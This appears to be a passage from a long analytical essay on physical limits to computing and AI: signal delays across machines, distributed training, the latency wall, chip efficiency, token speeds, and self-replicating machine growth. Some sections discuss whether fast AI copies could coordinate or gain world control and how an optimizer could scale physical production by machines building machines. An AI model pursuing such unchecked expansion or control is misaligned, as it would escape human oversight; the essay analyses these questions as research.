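| Sandberg's shell of computers around the Sun | 7 × 10¹⁴ |

If every step of a calculation needs a result from the far side of the machine, a machine of width L can complete at most c/L steps per second, however fast its parts are. The limit is three billion steps per second for a ten-centimetre machine, a million for a 300-metre data centre, and 15 for a machine that spans the Earth. Such a calculation should run on the smallest machine that can hold it. A calculation whose parts rarely need each other's results can benefit from a larger machine's extra memory, cooling surface and room for processors.

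Lloyd's ratio also determines how reliable the parts have to be, because information about errors cannot leave the machine faster than light. In the time light takes to cross the laptop, the machine could at best expel its whole memory about once, while each bit flips 10¹⁰ times. This gives about the same maximum error rate as Lloyd's calculation based on overheating. Making a machine larger without slowing its parts down reduces the error rate it can tolerate.

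Wiring also takes up space. Sandberg's planet-sized computer is a diamond sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, close to the largest that could support its own weight. Its processors are 0.3 millimetres wide, so light can cross each one in a single step. Only 1% of the links between processors are long, but they fill nearly all of the sphere, and the processors form a layer 1,350 metres thick on the surface.

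### One mind or many?

If a machine had half of its hardware in Spain and the other half in New Zealand, both running at a million times human speed, each half would wait at least 37 hours of its own time for the other to answer a question. The halves could work on a long project together, as two people can write a book by exchanging letters every few days, but they couldn't share a train of thought. Each would have to make most of its decisions alone, using old information about what the other was doing.

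Sandberg thought a very large mind could cope with signal delays by working in layers, as the human brain does. Local circuits in the brain handle most perception and movement quickly, with slower systems used when needed. A person experiences a single self, even though some actions begin several hundred milliseconds before the person is aware of them. A planet-sized mind could have more layers, with the highest ones acting slowly over the whole machine. This seems plausible, but the fast thinking would still happen locally. The mind as a whole could set goals and share discoveries, but it could not react to an event before a signal reached it.

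Cannell expected distant groups of fast minds to grow apart. For most of history, he argued, a message took months to cross a continent, over a billion times as long as a nerve cell takes to fire. New ideas and habits appeared locally faster than they could spread, so languages split and cultures diverged. Modern networks have cut the ratio to around a hundred, but speeding up minds a millionfold would raise it to about 10⁸, as it was before the telegraph. He thought a billionfold speed-up would make a world government, or any single agent in control of the world, unlikely or impossible.

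Several readers objected that Cannell was treating AI systems too much like impatient people. He had also argued that fast minds would lose interest in exploring space, and one reader replied that an AI whose goals required distant communication could wait. Another pointed out that he had not separated latency, the delay before data arrives, from bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second. Engineers can increase bandwidth by laying more cables, but this does not make the first bit arrive sooner.

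The objection about patience seems right to me, and it also weakens the argument about control. Human cultures diverge because people's goals and beliefs change. Copies of one program with the same fixed goals could agree on a plan in advance and follow it without exchanging messages. But if the copies kept learning from different experiences, their plans might become incompatible, and if they ran fast, this could happen long before anyone elsewhere noticed. Delay slows central control, but whether it leads to conflict depends on how stable the copies' goals are.

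### Where should a trading machine sit?

One commenter on Cannell's essay noted that some programs in financial markets already decide too quickly to get an answer from similar programs more than a few kilometres away. By the size rule, a program that must act within 10 microseconds can get an answer only from a machine within 1.5 kilometres.

In *Relativistic Statistical Arbitrage* (2010), Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer asked where a trader should put a computer that trades on two distant exchanges. Some firms trade pairs of securities whose prices usually move together. If the prices drift apart, the firm buys the cheaper security and sells the other, so it needs to know both prices. Price updates that leave both exchanges at the same moment first meet halfway between them.

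New York and London are about 5,570 kilometres apart, which light covers in 18.6 milliseconds. A computer at the midpoint receives prices from the exchanges in both cities 9.3 milliseconds after they are set, and its orders reach both exchanges at 18.6 milliseconds. A computer in London receives the New York price after 18.6 milliseconds. It can trade in London at once, but its order doesn't reach New York until 37 milliseconds after the prices were set.

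Wissner-Gross and Freer calculated the best places to put a computer that trades between pairs of 52 major exchanges. The best place for each pair depends on how the two prices behave, and many are in the ocean. An intermediate position helps only with decisions that need both prices, because a firm with a computer at each exchange can react to local news immediately. For an optimizer that acts in many places, this suggests putting fast local controllers wherever quick reactions matter and making joint decisions somewhere between them.

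### How distance affects AI training

Training a large neural network takes many updates, one after another. For each update, the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), pass a batch of text through the network's layers, work out how each parameter (an adjustable number) should change, and combine their results.

Inside one cluster, equipment and software cause most of the delay. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives a delay of about 1 microsecond for a message over InfiniBand, a fast network that links GPU servers. Combining results among eight GPUs in one server takes around 10 microseconds, long enough for light to travel three kilometres. Even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic calculation in a neural network, took 4.5 microseconds on the tested chip. These delays mattered little at the time because a typical multiplication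 in a large training run took 1 to 10 milliseconds.

Companies have started to spread training over several sites, mainly because a single site cannot always get enough power. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained this way, though the distances between their data centres are not public. The usual method is data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of every batch. The sites then have to exchange results only once per update.

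In a test by NVIDIA, 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometres away in Ashburn, Virginia, trained a model with 340 billion parameters. A signal and its reply took 21 milliseconds, about twice the minimum for that distance in fibre. The GPUs achieved 49% of their maximum calculating speed, compared with 51% when they were all in Chicago. This is the company's own measurement, and it covers only two sites with a good connection, but a loss of about 4% is small for that distance. NVIDIA also added support for links between data centres to its communication software, which Lockwood, in *Multicluster training*, took as a strong sign that training across data centres was becoming mainstream.

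Larger networks also look feasible. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concluded that a 10-gigawatt training run could technically be spread across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Light would take about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network.

### Synchronizing less often

Sites can also exchange results less often than once per update. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many updates, and then the sites merge the copies, which by then differ slightly. If they merge every 100 updates, the delay between sites adds a hundredth as much time. But the merged model may learn less from each update, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that training over long distances is somewhat less efficient.

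Models trained over slow connections have grown quickly. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, they had about 10 to 30 billion parameters until June 2025, when a method for training more than 100 billion appeared. 0G, the company promoting that method, claims in *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training* that it achieves 357 times the throughput of ordinary synchronization. The same post describes Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from March 2026 whose training compressed the exchanged data 146-fold. Compression reduces the bandwidth needed but not the time a signal takes to travel. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2026, lets a training run continue when some of its hardware fails and can use different kinds of chips together.

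Volunteers with ordinary hardware can take part too. Pluralis, a company that develops such methods, says it trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that training at the scale of the largest models is technically feasible this way and that the field is growing about twentyfold a year. But developers in the field are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade. The number of chips seems to be a bigger obstacle for them than distance.

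### The latency wall

Delay could eventually limit the size of training runs even within one cluster. Each update has to finish before the next begins, and within an update the data must pass through the layers in order. Adding more chips does not let these steps run at the same time.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives the limit. Suppose a model has N parameters and its developers train it on 20N tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. If each update uses a batch of B tokens, training takes 20N/B updates. In each update, the data pass forwards and then backwards through n layers, with two matrix multiplications per layer each way. If each multiplication and the communication after it take at least a time t, an update takes at least 4nt. The whole run then takes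 at least 80Nnt/B, so a run of length T can train at most

N = TB / (80nt)

For a three-month run with a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the result is about 370 trillion parameters. Such a run would make nearly two billion updates of at least 4.3 milliseconds each and take about 1.6 × 10³¹ floating-point operations (FLOP), the multiplications and additions that make up training. Epoch AI rounds this to 2 × 10³¹. The largest known run at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵.

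The same formula shows why companies split the data, rather than the layers, between distant sites. Suppose two sites as far apart as NVIDIA's have enough bandwidth and take 10.5 milliseconds, half the measured round trip, to exchange results. The largest possible three-month run then depends on how often the sites communicate.

| How often the two sites exchange results | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
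| After every matrix multiplication | 10²⁵ |
| Once per update | 1.4 × 10³⁰ |
| Once per 100 updates | 1.5 × 10³¹ |
| Never (a single site) | 1.6 × 10³¹ |

If the sites exchanged results after every multiplication, they could not train even GPT-4, which took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. With one exchange per update, the limit on training compute is over 100,000 times higher. Delays between chips matter more when running a trained model, because it produces text one token at a time and every token has to pass through all the layers. Chips that generate a single stream of text quickly should therefore be close together.

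Bandwidth would limit training runs before latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that chips would start to spend much of their time waiting for data in runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP, which they expected companies to reach around 2027. They expected companies to reach the latency limit around 2031. A company can get past the bandwidth limit, inefficiently, by buying more chips and cables, but extra chips don't help at the latency limit.

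The dates are uncertain, partly because the limit grows with the square of the batch size. Each update uses an average over the batch, and beyond a certain threshold more data barely improve that average. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how that threshold grows for the largest models. Epoch AI calculated that if one optimistic result, published within days of its own, holds, the bandwidth problem would start at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Models with fewer, wider layers would also raise both limits, but little published research examines how much performance they would lose. DiLoCo alone does not remove the latency wall, because each copy of the model must still work through its own layers and updates in order.

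Faster connections would also help. Cutting the delay from 9 microseconds to 900 nanoseconds would allow a model ten times larger, and therefore a run with a hundred times as much computing. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubted that anything like present technology could reduce the delay further. Light travels only 270 metres in 900 nanoseconds, so chips that share a layer would have to be less than 270 metres apart, even if the equipment between them added no delay.

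## How far are today's machines from these limits?

An AI server on sale in 2026 performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ elementary operations per second for each kilogram it weighs. Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram of ordinary atoms is 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher, and his figure for the ultimate laptop is 33 orders higher. The server is much closer to the energy limit. It uses 10⁵ to 10⁷ times the minimum energy the Landauer limit allows for its calculations, depending on how many bits each calculation has to erase.

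### One server, by weight and by energy

The DGX B300 is a server with eight GPUs. NVIDIA gives its weight as 168 kilograms, its power consumption as 14.5 kilowatts and its speed as 72 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. Division gives

speed per kilogram = 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

energy efficiency = 5.0 × 10¹² FLOP per joule

The quoted speed is a theoretical peak. It probably assumes that the chips can skip half of the multiplications because they involve a zero, and real work runs slower still. AMD estimates that one of its cards reaches half its peak speed. But a factor of two or four matters little compared with the gaps between today's machines and the physical limits.

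Lloyd counted elementary operations, and each FLOP takes many of them. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI describe a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with about 370 transistors. The number of transistors grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so multiplying 8-bit numbers takes about 1,500. A round figure of 1,000 operations per FLOP gives 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second per kilogram.

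Counting transistors directly gives a similar answer. NVIDIA's older H100 GPU has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second, and typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each cycle. *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, by the physicist and AI researcher Dan Roberts, gives the weight of a server with eight of these GPUs as 130 kilograms. The server's GPUs therefore perform about 9 × 10¹⁷ switches per second per kilogram of server.

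| Quantity | Today | Limit | Orders of magnitude apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second per kilogram | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁴⁰ (ordinary atoms) | 22 |
| Operations per second per kilogram | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ (ultimate laptop) | 33 |
| Steps per second of one component | 2 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ (ordinary atoms) | 6 |
| FLOP per joule, if each FLOP erases 10 bits | 5 × 10¹² | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 7 |
| FLOP per joule, if each FLOP erases 1,000 bits | 5 × 10¹² | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 |

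About 16 of the 22 orders of magnitude come from the number of working parts, and 6 from their speed. The H100 server has about 5 billion processor transistors per kilogram, while Lloyd's kilogram has 10²⁵ atomic nuclei that each hold a bit. Most of the server's weight is metal, fans and power supplies, which do no computing.

Heat would prevent an ordinary machine from using all this room for improvement. The DGX B300 uses 86 watts per kilogram, enough to erase 3 × 10²² bits per second at the Landauer limit. If every operation erases one bit, throughput per kilogram can rise by only about five orders of magnitude before the machine needs more power.

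### How many bits does a FLOP erase?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) of Forethought made a similar comparison in a self-described rough research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* They reasoned that a FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it must erase about 8 bits. They added a little for intermediate steps and rounded to 10. The Landauer limit then allows 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. They estimated that present chips achieve about 10¹³, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude below that limit.

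Their figure for present chips is easy to check against makers' specifications. All the speeds below are peaks for 8-bit numbers.

| Machine | FLOP per second | Power | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI350P card | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 600 W | 3.8 × 10¹² |
| NVIDIA DGX B300 server | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 14.5 kW | 5.0 × 10¹² |
| NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8 server | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 24 kW | 5.8 × 10¹² |
| NVIDIA Rubin GPU alone | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 1.8 kW | 9.7 × 10¹² |

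Only the newest chip reaches 10¹³, and only if the rest of the server is left out. The figure was therefore a few times too high when Davidson and colleagues published it, but the error changes the distance to the limit by less than a factor of ten.

The assumption of 10 erased bits matters more. An ordinary multiplier loses information at nearly every gate, so it erases hundreds of bits. To erase only 10, it would have to perform most intermediate steps reversibly. If chips remain fully irreversible, about 5 orders of magnitude seems a better estimate than 6.5.

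### How efficient can conventional chips become?

Ho and colleagues asked how far efficiency could rise without a change of technology. They considered digital chips that store bits as electric charge and lose nearly all of the stored energy as heat whenever they switch. They left out reversible logic, optical connections and designs that compute inside the memory.

Such a chip uses energy mainly to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. They estimated that a transistor needs between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules to switch reliably. Their figure for the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin, 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, is kT rather than kT ln 2, but their range is wide enough that this makes no difference. A 4-bit FLOP would require switching 30 to 3,000 transistors, where 30 assumes an extremely lean design.

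For the wires, the energy per FLOP is

energy = capacitance per metre × length × number of wires × voltage²

Wire capacitance per metre has barely changed in fifteen years, so most of the energy savings would have to come from shorter wires and lower voltages. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. In theory, transistors can still switch at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues doubted that a complex circuit would work reliably at that level and used 0.1 volts as their lowest value. They allowed for the average wire length per transistor to shrink from about 240 nanometres to as little as 12.5. With middle values for every parameter, the transistors and the wires would each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP.

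They drew values at random from all these ranges many times and got an average limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule, with one standard deviation being a factor of five in either direction. For 16-bit numbers they divided by 16, which gives a limit about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. GPU efficiency had been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years. At 16-bit precision, the Rubin GPU is only 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, so the limit is still about 130 times the Rubin's efficiency.

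The calculation depends heavily on how small transistors can get. Roberts cites estimates that silicon transistors can shrink by only another factor of four before heat causes errors. Ho and colleagues' most optimistic case requires them to shrink by a factor of nearly 20, but in the industry roadmap used for their pessimistic case, transistor spacing falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Two orders of magnitude therefore seems a fair central estimate for conventional chips, though an uncertain one.

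### Forethought's estimate of the total room

Davidson and colleagues added up all the ways AI developers could get more out of computing. They measured progress in effective compute, the amount of computing needed to get the same result with today's software.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude left |
|---|---|
| Present chip technology | about 2 |
| All chip technology, up to the Landauer limit | about 6 |
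| Software | about 13 |
| More chips, on energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, on all the Sun's energy | about 9 more |

The figure for chip production is calculated from electricity use. Data centres used 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10% to 20% of that. If AI's share of all electricity rose a hundredfold, it would reach 10% to 30%. Solar power on Earth could increase total energy capture about 3,000 times. Multiplied together, these two increases give a factor of 300,000, or 5 orders of magnitude. Collecting all of the Sun's output would multiply this by another billion.

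For software, they compared training a large model with a human childhood and education, which they put at 10²⁴ FLOP. They assumed that training a model two generations after GPT-4 would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If each FLOP in the model is as useful as one in the brain, better software could reduce training compute by at least 5 orders of magnitude. They expected a further reduction of 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives studying, their study material could be much better, and evolution had to build brains from living cells. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

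With chips at the Landauer limit, the total is 24 orders of magnitude on Earth's energy and 33 on the Sun's. Software makes up more than half of the Earth total and is the least certain part. No law of physics sets the software figure, and the extra 4 to 12 orders come from an estimate that Davidson had not yet published. The figure also depends on the starting point, because a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would leave 2 orders fewer. The energy figures are more certain, though they describe what the Sun supplies, not what anyone could afford to build.

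Roberts expected money to limit the growth of AI supercomputers long before physics did. When he wrote, the largest ones cost about $100 million and world output was about $100 trillion a year, so spending could grow by at most six orders of magnitude. He also calculated that roughly 10³⁷ GPUs gathered in one place would collapse into a black hole, which sets an absolute limit on size. He thought such limits matter only to people who imagine AI as infinitely powerful, and probably not to those who see it as a very important technology.

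### Why language models are slow at one thing at a time

All the figures so far measure throughput. A language model's serial speed is the number of tokens per second it can produce in a single stream of text.

To produce a token, the chip has to read from memory every parameter that the model uses for it. Some models use all of their parameters for every token, while others use only a small part, known as the active weights. According to NVIDIA (2025), the eight GPUs in a DGX B300 can together read 64 terabytes per second, or 8 terabytes each. If the active weights take up 50 gigabytes, one GPU needs

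50 GB ÷ 8 TB/s = 6.25 milliseconds per token

which is 160 tokens per second. The Rubin GPU reads about 20 terabytes per second and could produce 400. Faster arithmetic would not help, because the chip spends most of the time waiting for data. It can use that time to serve many people at once, reading the weights once and applying them to everyone's text. This raises throughput but not the speed that any one person sees.

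Splitting a model's weights among several GPUs lets the GPUs read the weights in parallel, but they then have to combine their results about twice in every layer. If a model has 100 layers and each combination takes 10 microseconds, roughly the delay within one server, the 200 combinations add 2 milliseconds to the time for each token.

| GPUs | Reading weights | Combining results | Tokens per second |
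|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 ms | none | 160 |
| 2 | 3.13 ms | 2 ms | 195 |
| 8 | 0.78 ms | 2 ms | 360 |
| 64 | 0.10 ms | 2 ms | 480 |
| No limit | none | 2 ms | 500 |

Amdahl's law applies again here, with the delay between chips as the part that does not get faster. Large groups of GPUs would do worse than the table shows, because combining their results takes longer with more GPUs.

*Inference economics of language models* (2025) also concludes that, for models serving many users, delays between chips limit speed more than memory bandwidth does. In its analysis, the shortest possible time per token is proportional to the number of layers but grows only with the two-thirds power of their width, so doubling the width, which quadruples the parameters, adds only about 60% to the time. In tests from 2022, versions of Google's PaLM model with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took 4, 13 and 32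 milliseconds per token. The largest had 68 times as many parameters as the smallest but took only 8 times as long.

### The fastest systems of 2026

Several companies now sell systems designed for serial speed. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX keeps the model's weights in fast memory on 256 processor chips. Before the model runs, software schedules each data transfer between chips to the exact clock cycle, so no chip has to wait for a signal that another is ready. The chips also send parts of a result while still calculating the rest.

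Amazon's Trainium3SR also uses fast memory on the chip. According to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026), a complete system has 512 gigabytes of this memory and can read 41,000 terabytes per second. Reading the entire memory would take 12.5 microseconds, while each token takes about 450 microseconds at Amazon's top speed of 2,200 tokens per second. Reading the weights therefore accounts for at most about 3% of the time per token, and calculation and communication probably take up most of the rest.

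People typically speak about 150 English words per minute and read silently at about 240. A token averages about three-quarters of a word, so these rates are roughly 3.3 and 5.3 tokens per second.

| System | Model | Tokens per second | Compared with speech | Compared with reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular AI agents, according to NVIDIA | various | about 60 | 18 times | 11 times |
| Cerebras | Kimi K2.6, a trillion parameters | 981 | 290 times | 180 times |
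| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,200 | 360 times | 230 times |
| Amazon Trainium3SR | Ergo | up to 2,200 | 660 times | 410 times |
| NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 3,431 | 1,000 times | 640 times |
| Taalas | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 17,000 | 5,100 times | 3,200 times |

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured the Groq speed. It also verified the Cerebras speed, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). Amazon and OpenAI reported their own figures. The developer Simon Willison reported the Taalas speed on his blog, Simon Willison's Weblog (2026).

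The smallest model ran fastest. With the trillion-parameter model, Cerebras was 6.7 times faster than the next-fastest cloud service that used GPUs and 23 times faster than the median, which was therefore about 43 tokens per second. A year earlier, Cerebras had reached 2,522 tokens per second with a 400-billion-parameter model, so recent progress has partly been in running larger models quickly.

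### Could a mind think ten thousand times faster than a human?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much larger claim in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book about the dangers of advanced AI. They say that physics permits geniuses who think "tens of thousands (if not millions or billions) of times faster than humans".

By one account, transistors switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest nerve cells fire only about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed 1,000 transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one nerve impulse, at a billion operations per second it could do the work of a million successive impulses each second, 10,000 times as many as the nerve cell.

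They admit that this covers only the impulse, not the calculation that determines whether a nerve cell fires. They would be surprised if that calculation needed many more than 1,000 steps in a row, because living things tend to compute in parallel. They concede that a simple version, with every cell either on or off and fixed rules built into the circuits, could not learn and probably could not do what a brain does.

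The argument also depends on having enough transistors to run every part of the brain at once. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses needed 100 transistors, the machine would need as many transistors as 125,000 H100 chips contain. In servers of the size and power that Roberts describes, these chips would fill about 2,300 cubic metres and use around 160 megawatts. By the size rule, a machine 10,000 times faster than a brain can be up to about 45 metres across, so the hardware would fit. A speed-up of 10,000 therefore looks physically possible with present transistors, though nobody knows how to connect them to make a mind.

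To run at a billion times human speed, the machine would have to be only about half a millimetre across. A cube of solid silicon that size has only around 60,000 atoms for each synapse. Even if each signal erased just one bit, the machine would give off about 290 watts through a surface of 0.015 square centimetres, nearly 200 times as much heat per square centimetre as a powerful chip produces now. Only a mostly reversible machine could avoid producing this much heat, and reversible machines waste more energy the faster they run. A speedup of "billions" is therefore much harder to defend than one of "tens of thousands", at least for a mind with as many working parts as a brain.

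Language models offer some evidence about how fast machines can think in practice. If nerve cells fire 100 times per second, a second of human thought can include at most about 100 impulses in a row. In the same second, a model with 100 layers that produces 1,000 tokens per second performs about 200,000 matrix multiplications in a row, or 2,000 times as many steps.

Today's transistors would allow much higher speeds than this. Each multiplication has to add up perhaps 10,000 products, which takes 14 rounds if the circuit adds them in pairs. If each round takes one clock cycle and the machine is a metre across, one multiplication and one crossing of the machine take about 11 nanoseconds. A token that needs 200 of these steps in sequence would take 2.2 microseconds, so the machine could produce about 450,000 tokens per second. Real circuits need several cycles per round and have other calculations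 to do, but a tenth of that speed would still be over 10,000 times as fast as human speech.

A machine that produces words faster than a person may not solve problems faster by the same factor, because it may need more steps. Suppose a model needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem that takes a person one minute. At 60 tokens per second, the model takes nearly three minutes. At 1,000 tokens per second, it writes 300 times faster than people speak but takes ten seconds, so it solves the problem only six times faster than the person. If the same 10,000 tokens solved a problem that takes a person a week, the model's advantage would be far greater.

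## How fast can an optimizer move and build things?

A steel bar one metre long needs at least 5.6 milliseconds to move by its own length, because a harder pull would break it. A one-millimetre bar needs at least 5.6 microseconds. Small machines can therefore keep pace with fast minds much better than large ones can, but each moves very little material. An optimizer that began with small machines and wanted large effects would probably have them build more machines. Their doubling time would then matter more than their initial number.

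### Why small machines move faster

When a motor pushes one end of a solid object, the other end stays still until the force reaches it. Forces travel through a material at the speed of sound in that material, about 5 kilometres per second in steel. The far end of a 50-metre steel crane arm therefore starts to move at least 10 milliseconds after the near end. At the same speed, the delay in a machine one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) long is 0.2 nanoseconds.

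Strength usually sets a stricter limit. Suppose a machine pulls a bar of length L and density ρ from one end with acceleration a. That end has to drag the whole bar behind it, so the stress there, the force per unit of area, is ρLa. If the material breaks at a stress σ, the acceleration can be at most σ/ρL. The bar covers its own length fastest by accelerating for half the distance and braking for the other half, which takes 2√(L/a). Putting in the greatest acceleration gives

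shortest time = 2L√(ρ/σ)

Strong steel breaks at about a billion pascals, so a steel bar needs at least 5.6 milliseconds per metre of its length to move that length from rest and stop. Its top speed during the move is √(σ/ρ), where σ is the steel's strength and ρ its density. This is about 360 metres per second for a bar of any size. Small machines cycle faster because their parts travel shorter distances.

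Large machines run far below this limit because they lack the power to reach it. A crane that lifts ten tonnes by 50 metres gives the load 4.9 million joules of energy. Lifting it in a minute takes about 82 kilowatts. Lifting it in a second would take an average of 4.9 megawatts, and the cable would have to withstand about 21 times the load's weight.

At the other extreme, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) describes an arm of four million atoms that the engineer K. Eric Drexler designed on paper. Its tip would move at only a centimetre per second, but because each movement would cover just ten nanometres, it could make a million movements per second.

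| Device | Distance moved | Speed | Time per movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction crane | 50 metres | 1 metre per second | 50 seconds |
| Human arm | 0.5 metres | 1 metre per second | 0.5 seconds |
| Housefly wing | 1 centimetre | 4 metres per second | 2.5 milliseconds |
| Drexler's molecular arm (a design) | 10 nanometres | 1 centimetre per second | 1 microsecond |

If machines move their parts at the same speed and handle a fixed fraction of their own weight in each cycle, halving their length doubles the material they handle per second for each kilogram of machinery. A tonne of millimetre-long machines could therefore process a thousand times as much material per second as a tonne of metre-long ones, but it would need up to a thousand times the power. Smaller size does not shorten long journeys, such as a ship's ocean crossing.

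### Do fast minds need small bodies?

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a society of "ems", software copies of human brains that can run at different speeds. To an em running a thousand times faster than a person and controlling a human-sized robot, a half-second arm movement would seem to take over eight minutes. Hanson argued that a faster mind naturally suits a proportionally smaller body, so this em's body would be about a millimetre tall. Its arm would finish the same movement in half a millisecond, which would seem like half a second to the em.

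Hanson noted that gravity would seem weaker and winds stronger to an em with such a body. A millimetre-tall robot takes about 14 milliseconds to fall its own height, which would feel like 14 seconds to the em. By the size rule, the computer running the em could be 15 kilometres from the robot and still exchange signals with it in what would seem like a tenth of a second.

The argument applies to a mind that steers one body, as a person does. An AI system could instead steer a thousand full-sized robots in turn and give each as much attention as a human operator would. It could also leave routine movements to simple controllers in the robots. Fast minds could therefore make good use of large machines. But if the movements in a task have to happen one after another, smaller machines would finish it sooner.

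### Growth by copying

If a set of machines can build an equal set in a time T, and the new machines can do the same, a starting mass M₀ grows in a time t to

M = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

Forty doublings turn one tonne of machines into about 1.1 trillion tonnes, roughly the mass of everything people have built. This takes forty years if each doubling takes a year, forty days if each takes a day, and just over 13 hours if each takes 20 minutes. Starting with a thousand tonnes instead of one saves only ten doublings. After thirty doublings, the machines would still have only about a thousandth of their final mass.

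Living things show how short a doubling time can be. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in a rich medium, and *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) puts the shortest possible time for a bacterial cell at about 500 seconds. In extreme environments, bacteria take around a thousand years, almost eight orders of magnitude longer. The fastest algae double in a couple of hours, and duckweed, a tiny floating plant, doubles in about two days.

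If a bacterium and its descendants kept dividing every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in about two days, but they run out of food long before that. Machines would face other interruptions. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, expected that a self-copying machine would wear out or be damaged after some number of copies, or that its owners would switch it to other work once they had enough machines.

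### How fast robot production grows now

Industry already grows by using machines to make machines, but it needs human workers at every stage. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly annual production had been doubling.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
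| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The figure for humanoid robots is a poor guide to the future because output started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. A sustained effort can speed up production, as it did in the Second World War, when the yearly growth of American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, or a doubling every eight months. But even with enormous government spending, synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry.

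New production also has to wait for new factories. Tesla's plant in Shanghai made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière put the minimum time for an urgent project in China at six to nine months, and the typical time in most Western countries at two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months.

Build times for the facilities behind AI vary even more. In 2024, xAI got a data centre with 100,000 GPUs running in 122 days, partly by using an empty factory. TSMC's first chip plant in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. By 2025, buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of several years. A developer that needs the building, the chips and the power has to wait for whichever comes last.

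A shortage of a single component can limit a whole industry's output. Humanoid robots, for example, need precise gearboxes called reducers, which turn a motor's fast rotation into a slow, strong one. Even if every suitable reducer now made went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots per year. Denain and Rivière estimated that if demand soared at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids per year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These estimates assume that people still run the factories, so they exclude any gain from robots building robots.

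### Could an automated economy double every year?

Once robots can do all the work in the factories that make them, growth no longer depends on the number of human workers. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expected AI to start by directing human workers so that they produce more. Robot factories using present technology would then double in number about once a year, and very small machines might eventually do so in days or weeks.

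The physicist Damon Binder reached a similar figure for present technology in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), using US government records of what industries buy from each other. Binder assumed that AI could do all human cognitive work and operate robots, but that no other technology would improve. As a simplified example, suppose $100 worth of machines makes $80 worth of new machines in a year, after covering materials and energy, while $10 worth of old machines wears out. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock grows at a rate of 0.7 per year and doubles in ln 2/0.7, or about one year. Binder did the equivalent calculation for 402 industries at once, using a method devised by John von Neumann.

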